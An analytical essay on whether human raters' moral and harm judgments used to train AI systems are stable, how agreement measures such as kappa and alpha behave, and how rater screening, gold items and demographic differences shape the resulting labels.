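Testing whether raters repeat their moral judgments takes planning. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney, given facts such as the patients' drinking, criminal record and years on the waiting list. Six of the choices appeared twice in each of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. People who answered differently within a session were probably careless or found the choice very close, while those who were consistent within sessions but not between them may have changed their minds. Keeping people for that long is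 also hard. Although 404 completed at least three sessions, only 132 completed all five. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) gave similar choices to groups of 30 and 82 people, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Both papers treat unstable answers as a problem for AI systems trained on such choices.

Asking raters to confirm an answer immediately is easier than retesting them later, but it mostly catches slips. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), people rated how acceptable an action was on a five-point scale, and the software asked them to confirm any rating that differed from a model's by at least a point. They changed 366 of 5,284 ratings, or 6.9%. Because they had only just answered, this figure is weak evidence of how they would have answered a week later.

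### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences at all before they worry about how to combine them. They divide raters' answers into four types:

- A **non-attitude** is an answer from someone who has no view on the question but has to click on something.
- A **constructed preference** is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever comes to mind. The rater may think of the mother's grief today and of honesty tomorrow.
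- A **measurement artifact** comes from a fault in the task or a misreading of it, for example when a rater confuses the two ends of the scale.
- A **genuine preference** reflects something the rater actually values, and it should survive a delay or a change of wording.

The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964 he reported that when people answered the same policy questions months apart, the correlation between their answers was close to zero for many people and many issues. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend leaving non-attitudes out of the training data or giving them less weight. They recommend asking better questions for constructed preferences.

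A constructed preference can still be a good one. Few people already have an opinion about lying to a parent about a dead dog, and a rater who works one out carefully is doing what the developer hoped for. But the developer gets only one label and can't tell from it how easily the rater might have given the opposite one.

### PRISM: the same reply scored twice

Ghafouri and colleagues used two existing datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, to show that unstable answers occur in real data. Neither was designed to test consistency, so they had to look for accidental repeats and near-repeats.

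In PRISM, where people scored chatbots' replies from 1 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of very similar prompts from the same person. In 136 of these pairs, or 19.9%, the person's scores for the replies were at least 15 points apart. In an appendix, they apply the same thresholds to a larger pool of 43,933 pairs and find a gap of at least 15 points in 54.9% of them.

Neither figure measures how often people contradict themselves. The similarity test compared the prompts, but people were scoring the replies. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical replies. In the other 71 pairs, the person may have liked one reply better. The same problem probably inflates the 54.9%, because up to four models answered each opening prompt in PRISM.

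Ghafouri and colleagues then narrowed the 136 pairs to 44 in which the prompt, the reply and the model were all the same. The scores in these pairs were 15 to 90 points apart. The researchers read each case and classified it:

| Type | Cases | Average gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | 36.5 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | 33.1 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | 31.0 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | 22.0 |

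One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times, giving it scores of 10, 50 and 100. The researchers called this a non-attitude, since it is hard to see what preference could produce those scores. Another person gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers called this a constructed preference, because the reply could look balanced or evasive.

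The table's 57% rate of non-attitudes applies only to the 44 sampled cases. All of them were in the sample because their scores disagreed, so Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are overall. The cases also have little to do with ethics. Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned greetings, thanks and the like, and the other seven concerned factual questions. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed and one as genuine.

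The two scores may also have been given at almost the same time. After the opening turn in PRISM, Kirk and colleagues showed people two replies from the same model to the same prompt and had them score both together. One of the 44 cases is a reply to the message "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." The model probably produced the same sentence twice and the person scored both copies on one screen, since it seems unlikely that someone typed this message in two separate conversations and got identical replies. People scoring identical replies together may have moved one slider down because they thought they had to prefer one. The difference in scores would then be a result of the task's design, not evidence that their opinion had changed.

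### PluriHarms: the same request in other words

PluriHarms has no repeated items, but all 100 raters scored the same 150 requests for harmfulness. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of requests with similar meanings, which gave them 673 cases of one person scoring both requests in a pair. In 35.7% of these cases, the two scores were at least 15 points apart.

Similar requests in PluriHarms can differ in harm, often by design. Li and colleagues started from 5,692 risky requests and had a language model write eleven versions of each, from innocent to clearly harmful. An algorithm then chose the final 150 and could keep two versions of the same original. Two similar requests may well be versions of one original, written to deserve different scores.

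Ghafouri and colleagues took account of this by sorting the pairs. In four pairs, they judged one request to be worse than the other. In a pair about pupils' records, for example, one request covers only grades and the other covers personal details. Raters gave them average scores of 28 and 51, which looks like good judgment. For such pairs, they counted a rater as inconsistent only if the milder request scored more than 15 points higher, which happened in 7.9% of cases. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version.

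The other three pairs test wording, because the researchers judged the two requests to be equivalent. In 16.7% of these cases, the same person's scores were more than 30 points apart. The pairs differed a good deal:

| Subject of both requests | Average score, first wording | Average score, second wording | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
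| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

Almost everyone considered the Goldman Sachs questions harmless. Two scores near zero can't be 30 points apart, so the low figure in the first row isn't evidence that raters answered these questions more carefully.

The reactor pair includes the most extreme case, a person who gave one wording 100 and the other 0. The two requests may not be equivalent, though. One is about rapidly increasing reactivity while ignoring alarms, which sounds like sabotage. The other is about maximising power output, which an operator might want, although it also involves suppressing the automatic shutdown. On average, raters scored the first request 15 points higher. They may have responded to alarming words or to a real difference in purpose. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent,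 and Ghafouri and colleagues say an independent check would strengthen the result.

The app pair is the best evidence of the three. The averages are almost identical, so raters as a group saw no difference between the requests, but more than a fifth of them changed their scores by over 30 points, some up and some down. Even here, some may have had reasons, because one version specifies finding weaknesses "without exploiting them" and the other asks for detailed steps. Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey with reworded items, in which two of the 15 participants (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart.

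### Noise or inattention

Individual raters' instability may not matter much if their lapses are random. The errors should cancel out with enough labels, and a developer could model the noise better. Ghafouri and colleagues are open to that, but reply that the errors they describe are systematic, because they follow the wording of an item or the design of the task.

Their data contain both kinds. In the app pair, the swings cancelled out almost perfectly across 90 people. A reward model trained on many such labels would be little affected, though one trained on a single label per item could still learn something odd. In the reactor pair, the average score shifted. If the requests are equivalent, hiring more raters would only measure the effect of the wording more precisely.

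Ghafouri and colleagues argue against the simpler explanation that raters weren't paying attention. They note that PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and that the remaining raters could tell clearly harmless items from harmful ones. They also argue that inattention should affect all kinds of items, whereas in PRISM the type of inconsistency depended on the content, with non-attitudes on greetings and constructed preferences on moral questions.

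The argument from PRISM is weak because the researchers used the content to decide the type of inconsistency. They reasoned that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting, so they called inconsistent scores for greetings non-attitudes. They say that content informed their decisions without dictating them, but the pattern is still mostly a product of their method. A bored person could easily have given the scores of 10, 50 and 100.

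The attention checks are a better answer, though they can't rule out a lapse on a particular item. Someone who skims will still get the weather in Seattle right but could miss the half-sentence that makes a technical request about reactors dangerous. Some of the large gaps very likely come from skimming and others from people who read carefully and were torn, but we can't tell which from the scores alone.

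### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. This sounds like the most important result for developers, since it suggests that unreliable people are deciding what counts as harmful. But the measure of inconsistency behind it involves no repeated or reworded items. For each rater $a$ and each theme $t$, such as child harm or privacy, it is

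$$\frac{\text{Var}_{a,t}}{\mathbb{E}\left[\text{Var}^{\text{rand}}_{a}(t)\right]}$$

The ratio's numerator is the variance of a rater's scores for all requests on one theme. The denominator is the average variance of the same rater's scores within random groups of the same size, drawn from all the requests they scored. A ratio well below 1 means that the rater gives requests on the same theme similar scores.

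Suppose two people each score five requests about child harm and five about privacy. One gives 100 to every request about children and 20 to every request about privacy. Her ratio is 0 for both themes, so she counts as perfectly consistent. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 within each theme, because some requests are much worse than others. His ratio is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues associate with weak or absent preferences. Yet he may be the more careful judge, and he might give the same scores next month. PluriHarms was designed to include requests at many levels of harm, so a good rater's scores should vary within a theme.

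Raters in the more consistent half by this measure gave scores about 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues infer that inconsistent raters are more permissive, but the ceiling of the scale could produce the same pattern. Dividing by the random variance corrects for this when a rater scores everything about 95, because the numerator and denominator are both small and the ratio is near 1. But a rater who scores every request on the gravest themes close to 100 and uses lower scores elsewhere has a high average and still gets a low ratio, because their scores on those themes have almost no room to vary.

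The 18.6% is hard to reconstruct. In the simulation in the appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters per request and took the majority verdict, counting a score above 50 as harmful. The verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. Seventeen out of 150 is 11%. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7%, which may be where the published figure comes from. Li and colleagues also deliberately chose mostly borderline requests, for which the majority verdict of five people changes easily anyway. A fair test would be to count how many verdicts change when the developer discards a random half of the raters.

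Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting labels in this way produces a better reward model. Trying it is particularly risky for ethics tasks, because a rater torn between honesty and kindness may well answer the daughter's question differently on two days. If the developer removes such raters, the reward model learns only from those who found the question easy.

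### Order effects, even among philosophers

Raters judge items one after another, so an earlier item can affect how they judge a later one. Psychologists have studied this with two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. In the Switch case, you can divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the Push case, you can stop it only by pushing someone in front of it. People tend to find diverting the trolley less acceptable when they have just judged the Push case.

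Professional philosophers are also susceptible to order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared them with two other groups and found effects of similar size in all three. Among philosophers who saw Switch first, 54% rated the two cases as equivalent, a smaller share than among those who saw Push first. The order also affected the principles they endorsed. Later in the study, 62% of those who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which says that harming someone as a means to a good end is worse than harming them as a side effect. Philosophers who had seen Push first were less likely to endorse it. Those who judged the cases differently seem to have then adopted a principle that justified the difference.

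The researchers found similar effects with cases about harmful acts and omissions and about moral luck, where two people behave alike but only one causes harm. The effects didn't appear on every measure. Ethics specialists were no less susceptible than other philosophers. According to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy website Daily Nous, later studies have confirmed the order effects.

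These experiments compared people who saw the cases in different orders, so they don't show any one person giving two answers to the same case. But they make it likely that many of the philosophers would have answered differently if the order had been reversed. They also complicate one of the checks that Ghafouri and colleagues propose, whether a rater takes a coherent position across related items. The philosophers who saw Push first looked more coherent because the question order led more of them to treat the two cases alike.

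Reflection doesn't seem to help much either. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested the trolley cases again, along with a disease problem in which the same outcome can be described as lives saved or as deaths. Wording and order both had substantial effects on philosophers, who were no less susceptible than other academics. The effects were just as large among participants who had to wait before answering and were encouraged to consider other versions of the case and other ways to describe it. A draft of the paper, *Professional Philosophers’ Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, adds that people who said they already had a stable opinion did no better. A developer therefore can't find consistent raters just by asking who has firm views, and would have to show them the same case again,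 after different cases and in different words.

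## When raters disagree on a moral question, is someone mistaken?

Raters who label a case the same way every time can still disagree because one of them has the facts wrong. Suppose each of the ten raters in the dementia case would give the same label every week, seven for the kind lie about the dog and three for the gentle truth. One of the three may have pictured a mother in the early stages of the illness, who would remember the next day being told that the dog was at the vet. That rater might switch after learning that she forgets within minutes, while another of the three might not switch whatever they learned about her.

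### Why ten raters might split seven to three

At least five things could have led someone to vote for the truth when most of the others chose the lie:

| Cause | What may have happened | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A slip | The rater meant to click on the other answer | Asking the rater to confirm the label |
| Unclear instructions | The rater judged which answer was more honest, while the others judged which was more useful | Rewriting the instructions and checking whether agreement rises |
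| Missing context | The rater imagined early dementia | Stating how far the illness has progressed and asking again |
| Different readings of a word | Asked which answer is less "harmful", the rater counted loss of dignity as harm, while the others counted only distress | Asking what raters mean by the word, or replacing it with narrower questions |
| Different values | The rater shared the others' view of the facts and the words but cared more about honesty | Ruling out the other causes and asking for reasons |

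A developer who has only the ten labels can't run any of these tests. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore collected reasons as well as labels. Their raters decided whether one sentence follows from another, explained each label, and later judged whether the explanations were valid. A label with no valid reason is an error, but two opposite labels can both have valid reasons.

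Having raters judge each other's reasons in a second round would work for some moral disagreements. A rater who chose telling the truth "because the dog might get better" has misread the question, and everyone could see that. But if the reason is that an adult has a right to know what happened to her dog, a rater who thinks comfort matters more may call it invalid, which makes the second round another vote on the moral question.

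Plain errors seem to cause a minority of disagreements, at least in general chatbot data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of items, and pure error accounted for fewer than 25% of those disagreements. Neither dataset focuses on ethics, so the share could be different for moral questions.

### What agreement scores measure

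Researchers usually summarise disagreement in a single number that corrects for chance. For two raters, the usual choice is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random in their own usual proportions.

Suppose two raters judge 100 actions, each calls 90 of them wrong, and they agree on 80. Random labels in the same proportions would agree slightly more often. Both raters would say "wrong" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the actions and "not wrong" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = −0.11. The score is negative because the raters never agreed that an action was "not wrong". Each rater gave that label to ten actions, and the other rater called all ten wrong.

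Now suppose each rater calls 50 of the 100 actions wrong and they still agree on 80. Random labels would agree on 50%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Kappa depends on the mix of items as well as on the raters. A dataset in which almost everything is plainly wrong can have a low kappa even though its raters rarely disagree.

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

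$D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels on the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole dataset. If some raters skipped an item, alpha uses the labels the item has, as long as there are at least two. On a rating scale, it can count a gap of four points as a larger disagreement than a gap of one.

Alpha can be low even when every item has a clear majority. Suppose ten raters split seven to three on every item in a large dataset, with the majority saying "wrong" on half the items and "not wrong" on the other half. On each item, 21 of the 45 possible pairs of raters disagree, or 47%. Two labels drawn at random from the whole dataset would disagree 50% of the time, so alpha is about 0.07.

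Neither measure shows whether a judgment is right, because both compare raters only with one another. Ten people with the same prejudice would get a perfect score. Fear of losing pay can also produce agreement. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes workers who suppress their own views and guess what the customer wants for this reason. The review goes too far in claiming that high agreement requires removing dissenting raters or labels, since Röttger and colleagues achieved it with detailed guidelines alone.

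Low agreement doesn't prove that the data is bad. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023), 262 people rated how offensive online comments were. Individual raters disagreed a lot (agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.29), but their average ratings were fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.67 with the scores from an earlier study of the same comments.

### The item, the rater or the task

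Some moral questions divide people more than others. Lourie and colleagues estimated how well an ideal forecaster could predict verdicts on their Reddit anecdotes if it knew exactly how the community divides on each one, but not how any particular member will vote. Its F1 score would be only 0.71, compared with 0.85 on the companion set, where crowdworkers picked the less ethical of two short actions. Part of the difference arises because the anecdotes have five possible verdicts and the pairs have only two. The anecdotes are also much longer and more complicated, which gives people more to disagree about.

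Some of the disagreement over the anecdotes has nonmoral causes. Software extracted the verdicts from people's comments, and when Lourie and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they found that about 9% of the comments counted as blaming the poster did not. Members also lacked context because each poster told only their own side. Only 2.1% of the verdicts were requests for more information, but many other members may have guessed at the missing details and reached different verdicts as a result.

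In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev looked for the source of disagreement by having the same people label the same data in two ways. They used 720 items from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two answers to one prompt. The raters were 33 computer science graduate students, not crowdworkers, and two of them labelled each item. In one task, they scored each answer's quality from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better answer or neither, and said whether the difference was small or large. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

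| | Scoring each answer | Choosing between answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of raters with the same preference | 54% | 59% |
| Kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Cases of strong disagreement (three points or more) | 9.8% | 13% |

The overall level of agreement was similar in the two tasks, but raters disagreed strongly on different items. The two sets of strongly disputed items had an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with roughly 0.11 to 0.15 expected by chance. The students were hardly more consistent with themselves than with one another. A student's labels in the two tasks implied the same preference for only 60% of items.

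Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the individual items. Their results don't quite show that. Nobody did the same task twice, so some of the students' changes of mind may reflect the ordinary inconsistency that appears whenever people repeat a judgment, rather than the effect of the format. The results do count against the idea that most disagreement comes from a fixed set of hard items that a developer could find once and set aside.

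With only two raters per item, it is also hard to know how divided people in general would be. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more labels. In one part of their study, 123 people in the United States judged the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers recruited raters from different age and ethnic groups, and later removed 19 for poor work. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and the researchers counted a "yes" to any of them as a judgment that the conversation was unsafe.

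Google's in-house safety experts judged the conversations too, and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of conversations the experts said unsafe and the crowd said safe, while the reverse happened in only 4%. Random mistakes would have produced differences in both directions, so they can't explain most of this gap. The experts may have recognised dangers that laypeople missed, or they may have applied a stricter standard, since they also write the guidelines for raters. Majority voting probably contributed as well, because a conversation that 45 of 100 raters consider unsafe is labelled "safe" if the other 55 consider it safe.

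The labels fit two explanations. Many raters may have been mistaken because they overlooked real dangers that the experts saw, or the company's policy may be stricter than most people's own standards, in which case the raters answered honestly and the experts were applying a different rule.

### How much raters' backgrounds explain

In one DICES conversation, someone suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully says it will be there when they return. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) reports that 70% of the 23 Black raters called this unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 White raters. Differences by gender (61% of women, 55% of men) and age (67% of the oldest group, 55% of the youngest) were smaller.

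The 34-point racial difference is large, but with so few people the margin of error is about 27 points either way. People of the same race also often disagreed. Nine White raters called the conversation unsafe, and seven Black raters did not. Although Homan and colleagues chose this conversation because it illustrates a difference between groups, race accounts for only about 11% of the variation among these 48 people's answers.

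Across many items, background usually explains less. Li and colleagues collected demographic and psychological information about the 100 people who scored requests for harmfulness in PluriHarms:

| What the model used to explain the scores | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Raters' traits, such as education, politics and moral values | 2.3% |
| The same traits and combinations of them | 6.9% |
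| Features of the requests, such as the type of harm | 27.3% |

Raters who were male, liberal or more educated tended to give lower scores, and those with more experience of online abuse gave higher ones. Race, religion, income and sexual orientation had no clear effect by themselves. Li and colleagues point out that the 2.3% was bound to be small, because most of the variation comes from differences between requests. Almost anyone will score a request to traffic children higher than one about the weather. But even if we set aside the 27.3%, traits explain only about 3% of the remaining variation, or about 9% if we include combinations of traits.

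These figures may still overstate the importance of raters' traits. The models of those traits accounted for differences between requests but not for each rater's personal habits. If one highly educated rater scores everything 20 points low, her 150 scores can wrongly appear to be evidence that education lowers scores.

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) avoided this by giving each rater a separate baseline when they analyzed four datasets on harmful language. One was the set of offensiveness ratings with an alpha of 0.29. The original analysis of those ratings had found that people aged 60 to 64 rated comments about 0.3 points higher on a five-point scale than people under 26, with no clear difference between women and men. Once each rater had a baseline, no demographic trait had a clear effect by itself in this dataset or in another on hate speech.

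Some combinations did have an effect. In the hate speech data, age mattered more among people with strong political views. Older conservatives gave lower ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. A developer who looked only at each age group's average would miss this reversal. In the offensiveness data, openly hateful words raised older people's ratings more than younger people's.

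The best evidence on whether a rater's country affects their ratings comes from a dataset with 4,309 raters in several parts of the world. Maurer and colleagues randomly split these raters into two halves and analysed each separately. Country, age and gender had no clear effect by themselves that appeared in both halves. The only trait with a clear effect in both halves was how much the rater cared about protecting others from harm. About half of all the effects failed to appear in both halves, so a group difference found in one sample may well disappear in the next. Maurer and colleagues used a method that shrinks small or uncertain effects towards zero, so these results don't prove that country makes no difference.

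Raters' politics sometimes matters more than their other traits. For posts about US elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) reports that raters' ideology was most strongly related to whether they labelled a post as speculation. The strength of this link was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 7% of the variation in the label. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), demographic information helped little in predicting individuals' ratings, except in a dataset of survey opinions, where political affiliation was very useful. In the other datasets with demographic information, ratings were better predicted by a short description of the person's values, which a language model had written from some of their other ratings. Differences between raters are therefore not just random, but age and gender predict them much less well than values do.

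Personal background could still play a stronger role in other rating tasks. In *iNews* (2025), adding detailed personal variables raised the explained variation in people's emotional arousal at news stories from 13.1% to 28.6%. But those ratings concerned readers' own feelings, and answers to moral questions may not follow the same pattern.

Comparisons between AI systems and demographic groups raise the same problem of variation within groups. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 language models with 100 raters in the United States on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, the main source of Delphi's training data. Fifty people had rated each rule on a five-step scale by estimating how many others would agree with it. For each model, the researchers found the groups whose most common answers were closest to the model's.

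Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people in their thirties. The paper also reports that models tend to match people with higher incomes, but this pattern is less consistent. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three to people earning under $30,000. The researchers ran the test in August 2024, and developers have since replaced these models.

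Each group's most common answer can hide how little its members agreed. Among all the raters, alpha was −0.03, so two people's answers about the same rule differed about as much as answers about different rules. The models agreed somewhat more, with an alpha between 0.11 and 0.16 depending on how the researchers presented the question. But a survey could check the raters' estimates of how many people accept a rule. If one rater estimates fewer than 1% and another more than 90%, at least one is mistaken, even though the subject is moral.

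### Keeping disagreement or removing it

Munir and colleagues argue that disagreement is information about the variety of human experience, and that developers erase minority views when they treat raters as faulty instruments. In the lynching conversation, for example, a majority vote with more White than Black raters could pass the chatbot's reply as harmless, and the developer would lose a warning from the people most likely to recognise the threat. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a similar pattern in a set of labelled tweets. Overall agreement was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.25), but many demographic groups agreed strongly among themselves and differed from the majority. The analysis was preliminary, and the studies that allow for raters' individual habits suggest that such clear group differences are not typical.

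There is also a good case for removing some disagreement. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classes disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Noise can look like a minority opinion. Suppose all the attentive raters prefer answer A, but a fifth of the raters choose between A and B at random. About half of that fifth will choose B, so the developer will record a split of 90 to 10 and may try to accommodate a 10% minority that is only a product of random clicking.

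The two positions are compatible as long as the developer knows why people disagreed. Often the developer doesn't, and Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they need better ways to tell sincere beliefs from errors, poor task design and bad items. Homan and colleagues treated unusually frequent disagreement with others as one sign of an unreliable rater in the DICES data. They also looked at speed and repeated answers, and inspected each suspected rater's answers by hand before removing anyone. Without that inspection, they could have removed people just for having unusual moral views.

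For ethics tasks, a developer should look for evidence of error other than disagreement. A rater who judges a long conversation in two seconds, or whose explanation contradicts their label, has probably made a mistake, whichever answer they chose. Disagreeing with the majority is much weaker evidence, because thoughtful raters also do it. Agreement will rise whether the developer removes careless dissenters or thoughtful ones, so a higher kappa doesn't show that the developer removed the right people.

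A rater can also be attentive, well informed and sincere, and still be wrong. If the three raters who chose the gentle truth know how ill the mother is, understand the question and still think the daughter shouldn't lie, a developer couldn't find a mistake by checking their work. They may still be wrong about the lie, and so may the seven who approved of it, but showing that either group is wrong would take a moral argument about deceiving a parent who can't remember the truth.

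## How are raters chosen, trained and checked?

Checking a rater's work can show that someone clicked at random, misread the task or had a chatbot do it, but it can't settle whether the daughter may lie about the dog. The usual checks suit tasks with known answers, such as naming the object in a photograph, and work less well on moral questions, because a developer who marks a rater's judgment as wrong may simply disagree with it.

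### From application to removal

Someone who applies to rate a chatbot's answers may go through any of these steps:

| Step | What the developer does | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening test | Compares applicants' answers to sample items with its own | People who can't do the task | People who become careless once hired |
| Written instructions | Explains which standard to apply | Different readings of a word | People who don't read them |
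| Practice with feedback | Corrects each practice answer | Misunderstood rules | People who know the rules and ignore them |
| Gold items | Mixes in items whose answers it has fixed in advance | Guessing and declining effort | Errors in the developer's own answers |
| Attention checks | Tells the rater within an item which label to choose | People who don't read | People who read but don't think |
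| Repeated items | Shows the same item again later | Random clicking | Fixed habits, such as always choosing the longer answer |
| Timing checks | Flags very fast work | Rushing | People who leave the page open and do something else |
| Second reviewer | Has another person inspect some of the work | Poor reasoning and odd patterns | Mistakes that the reviewer shares |

Depending on what the checks show, the developer may retrain the rater, discard her labels or remove her from the project.

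Attention checks are easy to add. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which compared how people and language models judge posts about well-being, put three checks in every 30 posts and excluded the labels of anyone who failed two. A person clicking at random would pass half the time with two labels to choose from, and about one time in six with four.

Practice teaches raters the rules as well as screening out those who do badly. *Cicero* (2018) describes a system in which crowdworkers argue with one another about the correct answer. In early trials, many didn't understand the instructions, and timing data showed they had rushed through the training. Removing people who did badly on gold items was ineffective because it didn't teach anyone the rules. The researchers then turned the training into a quiz that introduced the relevant rules with each question and gave feedback on each answer.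 They dismissed people who ran out of retries before reaching the pass mark.

Such feedback suits prescriptive labelling, where raters have to learn the developer's standard, but it would spoil descriptive labelling, which is meant to record raters' own views. A trainee who is told that the correct answer is "the kind lie is acceptable" learns what to click in the next case about a confused parent, whatever she thinks of it.

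Inspection by a second person can have the same effect. For *BeaverTails* (2023), 70 full-time crowdworkers judged whether a chatbot's answers were harmful. At first, the workers and researchers disagreed about sensitive topics such as gun control and the legalisation of marijuana, which the researchers blamed on their own overly simple criteria. The researchers required at least 90% agreement on the batches they inspected. Over two months, agreement rose from 60–70% to around 90%. The rise could be due to better criteria and more practice, or to raters learning which answers the inspectors would accept.

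### InstructGPT and Anthropic

Ouyang and colleagues used four criteria to choose InstructGPT's raters. Applicants flagged sensitive text, meaning anything that could cause strong negative feelings, including judgemental or political material. They also ranked model outputs by quality. The researchers did both tasks themselves and measured how often each applicant agreed with them. Applicants then wrote answers to some delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7. Finally, applicants said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to assemble a team with broader knowledge.

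The researchers looked for about 75% agreement and a writing score of 6, but they applied these limits loosely and made the final choice subjectively. An applicant's agreement score fell if she didn't flag a joke about religion, whether she had overlooked it or had read it carefully and found it harmless. The test therefore favoured people who shared the researchers' sense of what is offensive, as well as people who noticed more.

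It isn't clear that screening made the labels more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters from the same suppliers without a screening test, to see whether people outside the training team would like InstructGPT's answers. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group. The groups may have judged different outputs, so the gap doesn't show that screening reduced agreement. These figures also don't measure whether the screened raters were better at spotting harmful text, which was the main skill the test was meant to select for.

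According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers selected crowdworkers by their writing rather than by their labels. They suspected that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the chatbot would also be better judges of its answers, and writing was easier to spot-check than choices. They began with workers in the United States who held Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification. They then evaluated only the most productive, roughly 20 people who had supplied about 80% of the data, and kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They banned a few others for very poor work.

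This procedure doesn't directly reject anyone for a moral opinion, but it can't detect an eloquent person with poor judgment, or someone who writes thoughtful questions and then picks answers at random. The crowdworkers agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time, which gives little support to the theory behind the procedure. Because so few people supplied most of the data, their individual judgments must also have heavily influenced what the reward model treated as harmful.

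Two earlier OpenAI projects had trouble judging raters, even though neither focused on moral questions. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers gave their supplier, Scale AI, about 100 example comparisons. Raters often had to compare texts so similar that neither was clearly better, and the resulting low agreement complicated Scale's quality control. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the researchers tried excluding raters with poorer agreement, but this didn't help.

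### A gold test of ten items

Suppose a developer gives applicants ten gold items and requires eight correct answers. If an applicant has the same chance *p* of getting each item right, her chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass})=\sum_{k=8}^{10}\binom{10}{k}p^k(1-p)^{10-k}$$

An applicant who is right 90% of the time has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight right, a 38.7% chance of nine and a 34.9% chance of all ten, which add up to a 93% chance of passing. The last column of the table shows a test four times as long with the same 80% pass mark.

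| Applicant | Passes with 8 of 10 | Passes with 32 of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | 93% | 98% |
| Right 70% of the time | 38% | 11% |
| Guesses between two options | 5% | Under 0.1% |

The short test stops nearly all guessers but admits more than a third of the people who are right only 70% of the time. If 60 of 100 applicants are right 90% of the time, 30 are right 70% of the time and ten guess, about 56 of the first group, 11 of the second and one guesser will pass. Roughly one in six of the people hired will then be from the 70% group. The longer test would cut that to about one in twenty, but it costs more and takes more of everyone's time.

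### When the gold answer is a moral opinion

These calculations assume that the developer's answers are correct. Suppose two of the ten gold items resemble the dementia case, and the developer has marked the kind lie as acceptable in both. A rater who believes the daughter should tell the truth will get both "wrong", so she needs to get the other eight right to pass. If she is right on 90% of ordinary items, her chance of passing is 0.9⁸, or 43%, while an equally careful rater who shares the developer's view has a 93% chance. Her chance is close to that of a rater who gets three items in ten wrong on average. If there are three such items, she can't pass.

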